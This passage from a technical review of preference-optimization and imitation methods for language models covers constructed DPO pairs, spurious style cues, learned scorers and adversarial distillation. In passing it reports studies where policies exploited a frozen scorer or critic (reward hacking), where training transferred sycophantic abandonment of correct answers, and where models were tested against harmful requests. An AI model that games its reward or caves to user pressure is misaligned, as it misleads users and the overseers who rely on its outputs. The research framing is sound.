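Filtering with the imperfect scorer leaves almost as many wrong labels as right ones, because so many more were wrong to begin with. Relabelling also keeps the pairs where the model's response was better, and the model can learn from these to avoid the demonstrator's mistakes.

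Repeated filtering can remove good demonstrations too. In the earlier normal example, where the demonstrator leads by one standard deviation, an average demonstration beats a random sample 84% of the time. To survive five passes it must beat five samples in a row, and the chance of that is only 42%, even if the model never improves. Morimura and colleagues tried dropping a pair only when the new response won by some margin, but this generally made results worse, so strict filtering may be better even if it removes some good demonstrations.

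Both remedies need a scorer that can recognise a bad demonstration. Morimura and colleagues trained their reward model on the same preference pairs as the language model. If those pairs were constructed by always preferring the demonstration, the reward model would learn to favour demonstrations, even bad ones. An outside scorer has its own biases, and one that favours machine-written text would discard the human style a developer wanted to keep.

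Rewriting a weak demonstration would keep its prompt in the training data. Morimura and colleagues mention replacing poor responses as a possible extension of their method. If a person corrects the demonstration, the original can serve as the rejected response, as in training on user edits. If the model rewrites it, the result needs checking and will probably sound more like the model.

The results on weak pairs suggest that a developer could keep the demonstrations as the chosen responses and change the rejected ones. The rejected responses could be samples from a smaller model or earlier drafts by the same writer. The chosen response would then usually be the better of the two, even if the model being trained could write something better than both. The experiments in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* used only text from language models, so we don't yet know whether this works with human writing.

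## Does the model learn quality, or only how to recognise the source?

When every chosen response comes from one source and every rejected response from another, the model can lower the loss by learning any feature that separates the two, such as length, formatting, a stock phrase or spelling. A model can therefore learn from pairs that don't show what is wrong with a particular answer, as one did from the shuffled solutions in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*.

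### A cue that predicts the label better than quality does

Suppose a firm trains a model on its archive of replies to customers. Every archived reply is correct and short, and every model sample is wrong and long. Let the implicit reward add $w_q$ for a correct reply and $w_b$ for a short one. The reward gap is then $w_q + w_b$ in every pair, so the DPO loss depends only on that sum.

| $w_q$ | $w_b$ | Loss on the archive | Gap between a long correct reply and a short wrong one |
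|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | −2 |

All three rewards fit the archive equally well, but the third prefers a short wrong reply to a long correct one.

If the sources overlap, the loss can even favour the wrong explanation. In the earlier normal example, quality had a standard deviation of 1 in both sources, and the demonstrator's mean was higher by 1. Suppose brevity is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both sources, independently of quality, and the demonstrator's mean is higher by 2. As in the derivation of SPIN's update, the best score is the log ratio of the two sources' probabilities. Here that is quality plus twice brevity, up to a constant.

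| Reward | Ranks the demonstration above the sample | Ranks the better of two answers from one source first |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 76% | 100% |
| Brevity | 92% | 50% |
| Quality + 2 × brevity | 94% | 65% |

A perfect measure of quality matches fewer labels than a measure of brevity alone. This comparison assumes unlimited data, so collecting more pairs from the same two sources would not help.

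Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a more general result for the feature model used earlier to analyse rejected responses, where $\delta$ is the difference in features between the two responses and $v$ holds the trained weights. While the gaps stay small, the optimum satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]\, v = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}[\delta]$$

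The model generally gives some weight to a feature that doesn't affect quality if chosen and rejected responses differ in it on average. Even without an average difference, the model can give the feature weight if it varies with quality from pair to pair. Constructed pairs are especially prone to the first problem because two writers nearly always differ on average in some feature.

### Reward models that picked worse answers

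Sun and van der Schaar tested which sources a developer should pair when training a reward model from demonstrations. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for prompts from Harmless and Helpful, two parts of a public dialogue dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 25,600 demonstrations for Harmless and Gemma 2B on 42,700 for Helpful.

When GPT-4 writes the demonstrations, a reward model trained to prefer them to the student's samples may learn what distinguishes GPT-4 from the student, such as its choice of verbs or its formatting. One solution is to leave the demonstrations out of the pairs and treat samples from the fine-tuned model as chosen and samples from the initial model as rejected. Both come from nearly the same network, so the differences should mostly reflect what the model learned in fine-tuning.

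To compare the reward models, they drew $N$ answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. The candidates all came from one model, so being able to tell GPT-4 from the student helped little. A separate, publicly available reward model then judged the selected answers. The last column shows how often the selected answer beat the one the model produces without random sampling.

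| Chosen in training | Rejected in training | Score, $N=2$ | Score, $N=50$ | Win rate, $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Initial model | 1.90 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Response people preferred | Response people rejected | 1.86 | 2.06 | 73.5% |
| Demonstration | Initial model | 1.69 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
| Demonstration | Fine-tuned model | 1.66 | 1.31 | 16.7% |

These results are for Harmless. When the pairs included demonstrations, choosing from more candidates made the selected answer worse, so the rewards were actively misleading. False labels could partly explain the last row, because the judge scored the fine-tuned model's answers above the demonstrations (1.79 against 1.70). That explanation is less plausible for the third row, where the rejected responses came from GPT-2 before fine-tuning.

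The same pairs were still useful for training a policy directly. On both tasks, DPO on pairs that ranked demonstrations above the initial model's samples scored higher than DPO on the human preferences. A policy can improve by copying GPT-4's style and substance together, whereas a reward model has to separate them to rank the student's own answers.

The successful pairing reduces the shortcut but can't remove it. Its ideal reward is $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model, so the reward is higher for whatever fine-tuning made more likely, including any of GPT-4's mannerisms that the fine-tuned model learned. Sun and van der Schaar also computed this ratio directly, without training a reward model, and got a slightly higher score of 2.38. When GPT-4 compared the selected answers, their reward model beat the one trained on human preferences on Harmless (42% to 23%,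 with the rest tied) but lost on Helpful (32% to 38%).

### Safety training with mixed sources

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the source of the responses had a large effect on safety. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then ran DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the responses and the labelling method. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the worst of five ratings.

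| Chosen | Rejected | Successful attacks, average | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response from an existing dataset | Own sample | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's response | Own sample | 54% | 30–66% |
| Larger model's response | Own sample | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Own best sample | Own worst sample | 14% | 1–29% |

On general benchmarks, the choice made almost no difference.

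The rows of the table differ both in how responses were labelled and in whether their sources were mixed. In the first three rows, a response's origin determines its label, while in the last two, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. Only the comparison between the last two rows isolates the effect of mixing sources, and they differ by 8 points. Much of the remaining gap could come from using a reward model to choose the responses.

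Wang and colleagues found evidence of a shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated chosen from rejected responses with nearly no overlap. But they couldn't find the cue. They took pairs that had led to a 51% attack rate and removed one difference at a time. The attack rate was 49% after matching average length, 60% after deleting formatting markers, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt. With 100 requests per test, even the nine-point rise could be chance. Likelihood displacement, which lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiments, is another possible cause of the successful attacks.

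### Traits that don't show in the pairs

Some differences between two sources may not be visible in any single response. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the pairs used to train OLMo 3, about half of which rank Qwen3-32B's response above Qwen3-0.6B's. They asked models 1,000 factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often each model switched to a wrong one. Qwen3-32B switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

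After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model abandoned correct answers under pressure about 12% of the time. DPO on the Qwen pairs raised this to 35%, and DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. Yet the data contained no examples of a model doing this. Agreement with the user was rare and about as common in chosen responses (5.9%) as in rejected ones (6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method ranked as most suspicious did not help.

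SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so much of the trait came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. The same mechanism could be useful with human demonstrations if the people who wrote them yield to pressure less than the model does. Blank and colleagues tested only responses written by models.

### Planting a cue and reversing it

None of these experiments controlled the cue. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) controlled it by building one into the training data. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the safe response was always preferred and usually had more emojis, then tested it on pairs in which the safe response usually had fewer. In a second task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating affected a hotel's true value. Seven other fields, such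 as the building's age, did not affect it but correlated with it in training, and the correlation was reversed in the test.

Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the cue, with the preferred label assigned at random. With 500 randomly chosen ties, accuracy on the reversed pairs was 59.3% for emojis and 74.6% for hotels. Choosing the 500 ties with the largest gaps in implicit reward raised accuracy to 68.4% and 92.1%. The model still got nearly a third of the emoji pairs wrong, even though the researchers knew what the cue was and could edit it out.

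*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives ties the opposite label from what style would predict, so the average difference in style cancels. It acknowledges that a correlation between style and facts can remain. *VaPR* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, makes each rejected response by editing the chosen one, which keeps length and style close. A developer could edit demonstrations in the same way, but the rejected responses would then lack the model's own mistakes. In the translation experiments on contrastive preference optimization, damaged copies of the chosen text were less useful than real model output.

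### When the source is the target

If someone wants a model to write like them, the model should mostly learn the features that identify their writing. If the doctoral student writes short, direct sentences and the model writes formal ones, it is correct to reward short, direct sentences. DITTO's success with individual users depends on such cues, and SPIN's derivation requires only these cues.

Even then, some cues are accidental. The student's seven emails also differ from model samples because they mention a thesis, and perhaps because the student's phone adds a signature. The model might also learn to avoid typical machine phrases without learning anything about this student. A developer can check by comparing the implicit reward of the student's emails left out of training with that of other people's emails on similar subjects. If both score equally far above model samples, training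 has taught the model to recognise human writing in general.

### Telling the cases apart

A cheap check before training is to see how well surface features predict the label. For a feature that is either present or absent, Curci and colleagues show that someone who sees nothing else can pick the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have the feature. If 10% of a person's emails and 70% of the model's samples open with a pleasantry, that phrase alone identifies the source 80% of the time. The calculation needs repeating for each kind of prompt, because a source that uses more bullet points in mathematics and fewer in conversation can look balanced overall. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar comparison in a production system, covering length, formatting, emojis and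 particular phrases.

A classifier can combine many such features. Curci and colleagues' classifier used 11 formatting features and no information about length. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. The features should be irrelevant to the task, because a classifier that reads the whole text may succeed by recognising quality. A high score shows only that a shortcut is available. The group's training runs give better evidence that the models used it. The implicit reward agreed with the labels about 27 percentage points more often on fixed pairs of models than on judged data, but benchmark results were worse with the fixed pairs.

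Length-matched pairs test only one cue, so they would have missed the formatting cue in the 83% case, where the two models' answers were already similar in length. Matching can also leave a strange sample, such as only the longest emails of someone who usually writes short ones. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, keeps all the training pairs and splits the evaluation instead. Accuracy on pairs where the chosen response was shorter started at only 57%, and reliance on style fell as data and model size grew. This doesn't contradict the theory that more data won't help, because collected preferences include many pairs that go against the length cue, while a constructed dataset may contain hardly any.

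Taking both responses from one source removes the difference in origin, but a judge or a test must then decide which is better. Using more sources also helps, though only partially. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and preferred those from the model with the higher benchmark scores. The average gain from DPO rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B. Three of the four models they trained improved more than with responses from a single pair of models, but all four remained well behind what they achieved with preferences chosen by a judge. Someone with only one demonstrator can vary the source of only the rejected responses.

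The most direct test of whether the model has learned quality is to collect pairs of human answers and pairs of model answers after training, have people judge which answer in each pair is better, and check whether the implicit reward agrees. In the brevity example, the learned reward would agree with 94% of the constructed labels but only 65% of judgements within a source. A reward based on brevity alone would agree with 50% of those judgements. About 200 judged pairs would be enough to tell 65% from 50%, since the standard error is about 3.5 points.

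## Do learned reward models and online discriminators make better use of demonstrations?

SPIN and DITTO use the policy's own probabilities to define the reward, so they have no separate reward model. A developer can instead train a second network, here called a *scorer*, to rank demonstrations above model samples, and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write responses that score well. GAIL trains simulated robots this way. If Swamy and colleagues are right that judging a text is simpler than writing one, a separate scorer should learn more from the same demonstrations.

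### The training loop

Online versions of this method repeat three steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Train the scorer to give the demonstration a higher score than the samples.
3. Update the policy to raise the expected score of its responses.

Most recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the third step. If $G$ responses to one prompt have scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, GRPO computes

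$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

and makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

The scorer usually trains on the Bradley-Terry loss. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score is then

$$r^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

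where $q$ is the distribution of the samples that the scorer trained on and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. This is the same log ratio as in the derivation of SPIN's update. A separate network therefore has the same ideal reward as SPIN, but the developer can keep it up to date as the policy changes.

The earlier example with three responses shows why that matters. The table leaves out $c(x)$.

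| Response | Demonstrator | Model at first | Score | Model later | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 90% | −0.41 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 0 | 8% | 1.32 |
| Third | 10% | 40% | −1.39 | 2% | 1.61 |

A policy that maximised the original scores without a KL penalty would write only the first response. Retraining the scorer during training reverses the ranking, because the model writes the first response too often. Once the model matches the demonstrator, all three scores are equal, so changing the policy would not raise its score.

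If the scorer is ideal and up to date, the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r^*(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E)$$

The loop minimises reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, whereas SFT minimises forward KL. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the steps.

### Is a separate scorer necessary?

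Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, keep the SFT objective but require the policy to be the best one for some learned reward, with the usual KL penalty. They show that this is equivalent to

$$\max_r \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde y)}{\beta} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $y$ is a demonstration and $\tilde y$ a sample from $\pi$. The requirement matters only if something limits the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability and the only demonstration is the third. SFT's optimum always writes the third. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy keeps a probability of $1/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$ on each of the others, or 4.5% when $R/\beta = 3$.

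Their first algorithm, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), uses a separate scorer. They used a 1-billion-parameter scorer to train a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on 10,000 dialogue responses, and the Pythia model's answers scored higher than those of an SFT model. But the reward model that judged the answers had also selected the training responses. They also trained the scorer only once, before updating the policy, so they didn't test continual retraining.

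The second algorithm, IRFT, has no separate scorer. It is SPIN with an adjustable number of sampling rounds. These are the averages on six tests for the Zephyr model, which started at 59.48:

| New samples drawn | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 epochs (SPIN) | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| Every 0.4 epochs | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| Every 0.25 epochs | 59.85 | 60.25 |

After four epochs, sampling five times as often as SPIN made no difference, and sampling eight times as often gave a lower score.

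Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning a reward can help even without model samples. Their version of a method called IQLearn adds one term to the SFT loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the demonstrator's next token and $s'$ is the text after adding it. A model computes a raw score for every possible next token. Adding the same number to all of these scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so SFT doesn't depend on their overall level. IQLearn uses that level as $v(s)$, an estimate of the reward still to come. The expression inside the square is the implied reward for one token, so the new term penalizes extreme rewards and links each token to what follows it.

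IQLearn generally matched or beat SFT, and produced more varied outputs, when used to fine-tune T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model on tasks that included summarisation, mathematics and translation. For English-to-German translation, BLEU on the test set rose from 32.34 with SFT to 34.63 with IQLearn. Adding model samples to IQLearn's training data lowered the score slightly, to 34.50 or 34.54 depending on the proportion of samples. On mathematics problems, adding model samples barely improved accuracy but made the outputs more varied.

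A simulation by Wulfmeier and colleagues suggests why samples added so little accuracy. They built a small maze in which 10% of moves go wrong. Training on the learner's own attempts raised the success rate by over 11% when the learner could return to the path after a mistake, but by much less when it couldn't. A language model is closer to the second case, since it can't take back a token.

The learned reward was also somewhat useful for ranking a model's own outputs, although training for this test used some model samples. The rank correlation between reward and quality was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. With plain SFT, the correlations were close to zero. For summaries and translations, quality meant overlap with a human reference, so the reward may partly measure similarity to the demonstrator.

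*Beyond Imitation* (2025) also avoids a second network. It derives a reward for each token from a finished SFT model and then improves that model with reinforcement learning.

### Online discriminators and fixed pairs

The largest tests of the full loop have been in distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which needs only the teacher's text. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs one score per response. It trains on the Bradley-Terry loss, with the teacher's response as the preferred one. GRPO then trains the student to maximise the discriminator's score, with eight samples per prompt. Before this stage, the student gets one epoch of SFT while the discriminator trains on the student's samples.

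The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, with about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat. SODA used the same teacher and prompt source with fixed pairs. The table sets GAD beside the earlier SFT and SODA scores, on which 50 means parity with GPT-4o:

| Student | SFT | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

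GAD beat SFT for every student, but Chen, Wang and colleagues reported higher scores for SODA, which also trained about ten times faster. The GAD and SODA scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little. Still, the scores are no evidence that the online discriminator made better use of the teacher's answers than fixed pairs did.

Length may explain part of GAD's lead over SFT. The 7B Qwen student's answers averaged 414 tokens after GAD, compared with 320 after SFT and 329 for the teacher, and the judge was instructed to consider level of detail. Human raters also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every match-up.

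Ma and colleagues reran GAD with three other judges. They also tested a version in which half of the discriminator's training pairs came from recent steps instead of the current one. The table averages four sets of prompts:

| Student | Judge | SFT | GAD | GAD with earlier samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
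| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD's lead over SFT ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. Keeping earlier samples added another 1.0 to 2.0 points without any extra discriminator training.

### When the model reasons before it answers

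A separate scorer has a clearer advantage when the model reasons before it answers but the demonstrations contain only final answers. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is then a sum over every reasoning text $z$ that could lead to it:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(a, z \mid q)$$

This sum is far too large to compute, and both SFT and DPO need the probability. A scorer needs only to read the answer.

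Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use this in a method called RARO. One language model plays both policy and critic. The critic sees the demonstration and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the one it takes for the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains both roles, with these rewards in the mathematical tasks:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
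|---|---|---|
| Picks the demonstration | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic therefore does best to declare a tie whenever it has less than a 55% chance of identifying the demonstration.

They trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must write an expression that makes 24 from four numbers, and GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the original. The baseline closest to SPIN was iterative DPO, which trained for three rounds on pairs that ranked the demonstration above a fresh model sample. The table gives its best round, with accuracy in the first four rows and win rate in the last.

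| Task | SFT | Iterative DPO | RARO | RL with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 34.2% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

RARO's result is the strongest for an explicit scorer trained on demonstrations, and it includes a direct comparison with DPO on constructed pairs. But the two methods differed in more than the scorer. The DPO models started from SFT on bare answers, which taught them to answer at once, while RARO's policy learned to try out combinations and correct itself. RARO also drew 16 samples per question, while DPO drew one per round. Training the DPO models on demonstrations that include good reasoning might close part of the gap.

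DeepMath is also an easy case for the critic because the demonstration is the correct answer, so the critic can often check whether the policy's answer matches it. Poetry is a better test of learning without a checker. RARO beat the published poem about four times as often as SFT did, though it still lost three times out of four.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses the same approach with a judge that evaluates one answer at a time, without seeing the reasoning. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator trained on human demonstrations with an exact checker, so the discriminator only has to assess what the checker can't.

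### A scorer that wins too easily

If the scorer can always tell demonstrations from model samples, its rewards may carry little information about which samples are better. In RARO, a critic that always picked the demonstration would give every answer a reward of 0, and the policy would learn nothing. GRPO's division by the standard deviation only hides this problem. Two samples with scores of 0.001 and 0.002 get the same values of $A_i$ as two with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, so the policy takes equally large steps even if the tiny difference is noise.

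Ye and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. Skipping the student's SFT stage, which left a wide gap between student and teacher, lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.7. Replacing the 3B student's discriminator with a 7B one lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Using a discriminator without any practice lowered the 7B student's score to 49.0, slightly below SFT, because the discriminator gave too little useful feedback.

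In Ma and colleagues' main GAD run, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. That figure would be 50% if the student had matched the teacher, so training ended far from a match.

Cai and colleagues found that without its reasoning step, RARO's critic always declared a tie, so every answer received a reward of 0.6 and the policy stopped improving. Accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5B model was 35.9%, about the same as SFT. Removing the tie option instead of the reasoning step gave 38.6%.

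### A policy that exploits an old scorer

Ye and colleagues also trained a discriminator on the student's samples, froze it, and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they kept retraining the discriminator instead, they saw no collapse at any point in the run.

Fresh samples alone don't always solve this, because a critic trained only on them can lose its ability to detect earlier exploits. When Cai and colleagues trained the critic only on current answers, the policy cycled through a few strategies that each exploited the critic for a while. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic labeled every comparison a tie. DeepMath accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. RARO therefore takes half of the critic's examples from a store of all past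 answers.

Ma and colleagues show how old samples also steady the scores. Suppose the teacher gives a correct answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal scores for the two answers then differ by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If half of the samples instead come from recent students that were right half of the time, the difference falls to 2.01. But the old samples add some bias. Once the student also reaches 80%, they would leave a difference of 0.77, which would keep pushing the student past the teacher. Ma and colleagues limit this bias by keeping samples from only about the last 16 steps.

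The form of the reward can let a model score higher just by changing the length of its output. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' version of GAIL, the discriminator gives a reward for every token. If those rewards are negative, the model can avoid them by stopping immediately. It can gain more by writing more if they are positive, and the summaries often ran to the maximum length. Adding an SFT loss helped, but GAIL remained very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

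### Loss of diversity

The loop minimises reverse KL, so it can drop some kinds of response even when training works as intended. Ye and colleagues confirmed this on toy data and regard it as an advantage for distillation, but it could be a loss for tasks such as poetry. IQLearn's more varied outputs show that learning a reward doesn't have to reduce diversity.

### When a separate scorer is worth the cost

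Sampling and the second network slow down training. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' tests on the smallest T5 model, an SFT update took 189 milliseconds, an IQLearn update took 196, and a GAIL update, including sampling, took 894. Training the 14B student with GAD took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. Each RARO step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with an exact checker, and RARO needed more steps.

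For ordinary chat with plentiful demonstrations, the evidence doesn't justify training a separate scorer, because SODA's fixed pairs did at least as well as GAD with much less computation. Where an exact checker exists, it is a better source of reward, since models trained with one beat RARO by 3 to 10 points. A separate scorer is most justified when the task requires reasoning, the demonstrations contain only answers, and no program can check those answers.

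A critic can also remain useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the critic choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament, with four votes per match. The 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, and the 1.5B model's accuracy on Countdown rose from 54.4% to 75.0%. The win rate for the 7B model's poems stayed at 25.0%. The tournament requires generating 16 answers and making 60 critic judgements per question, so it suits difficult questions more than routine ones. A smaller tournament, with four answers and 12 judgements, raised the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy to 63.4%.

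These gains contrast with the results for Sun and van der Schaar's reward models, which picked worse answers when given more candidates if their training pairs included demonstrations. RARO's critic had the advantage of reasoning about each pair and training on fresh samples throughout. RARO's tasks also had answers the critic could check, which may matter more, given the result for poetry.

None of these studies tested as few as seven demonstrations, so they don't show that a separate scorer would help someone with only seven emails. A large scorer could memorise all seven. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the scorer to a small set of interpretable features, and finds that it improves models both as a reward and as a way to choose among samples. Such a scorer has less room to memorise, and its owner can see whether it is rewarding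 short sentences or the phone's automatic signature.

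## When should demonstrations and collected comparisons be trained together?

Most of the preference pairs so far have been constructed ones. Many developers also have comparisons that people actually made. The firm with an archive of replies to customers may also have asked its staff to choose between pairs of drafts, for other customers' questions. It can use the two datasets in three ways:

- Train in sequence, with SFT on the demonstrations and then DPO or RLHF on the comparisons. This is the standard pipeline.
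- Minimise a joint objective, which adds a supervised loss on the demonstrations to a preference loss on the comparisons.
- Fit one reward model to both datasets and train the policy to maximise its reward.

Most of the supervised terms discussed earlier reused the chosen responses from the preference pairs. Separate demonstrations add prompts and responses that the comparisons don't contain.

### One likelihood for both datasets

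Fitting one reward to both datasets requires an assumption about how a reward leads a person to write what they write. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, assume that the demonstrator follows $\pi_r$, the best policy for reward $r$ under a KL penalty, as in the derivation of DPO. The joint log-likelihood is then

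$$\ell(r) = w \sum_{(x, y) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_r(y \mid x) \;+ \sum_{(x, y_w, y_l) \in \mathcal{P}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the demonstrations, $\mathcal{P}$ the comparisons, and $w$ sets how much a demonstration counts. In words: find the reward that best explains both what the demonstrators wrote and what the raters chose.

The gradient of the first term raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers that of samples from $\pi_r$, so the reward model still learns partly from constructed pairs. The second term trains it on judgements that people made. The method, called AIHF, alternates between improving the policy on the current reward and updating the reward.

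Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, to which the reference policy assigns equal probability, and let $\beta = w = 1$. Both terms then depend on $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, so a demonstration of A contributes the same to the likelihood as a rater's choice of A over B. Joint training estimates A's probability as its share of the pooled data. In sequential training, SFT sets the odds of A to those in the demonstrations, and preference training then multiplies them by the odds in the comparisons.

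| Demonstrations of A | Comparisons won by A | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 51% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 51% | 60% |
| 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 94% |
| 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 55% | 63% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 | 35% | 63% |

The first two rows are examples from Li and colleagues, in which A and B are equally good and the smaller dataset leans towards A by chance. Pooling gives the smaller dataset little influence, while sequential training gives it as much as the larger one.

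In the third row, the datasets agree, and sequential training gives A a higher probability than either dataset implies. This is an error if the goal is to match how often people write A, but developers usually run preference training to make the model write the better response more often, and for that goal it is an advantage.

In the last two rows, the model of the demonstrator is wrong. Raters prefer A 80% of the time, but demonstrators usually write B because it is quicker. The joint likelihood treats this habit as a preference. With ten times as many demonstrations as comparisons, the joint estimate favours B, and collecting more demonstrations increases the error. Sequential training still favours A, whatever the sizes of the datasets. Setting $w = 0.1$ would bring the joint estimate in the last row back to 55%, but a developer would need some reason to discount the demonstrations that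 much.

### Joint training of language models

Li and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN, demonstrations only | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| RLHF in the usual sequence | 0.71 | 0.90 |
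| DPO loss plus SPIN loss | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DPO loss plus SFT loss | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| One reward model for both (AIHF) | 1.17 | 1.19 |

The shared reward model did best by a wide margin, and halving the number of comparisons barely reduced its performance. Adding a supervised loss to DPO helped much less, and with 10,000 comparisons it did worse than ordinary RLHF.

This was a favourable test for pooling because the demonstrations were winning responses from the same comparisons, so both datasets reflected the same raters' taste. An archive that other people wrote for other purposes would be harder to combine with the comparisons.

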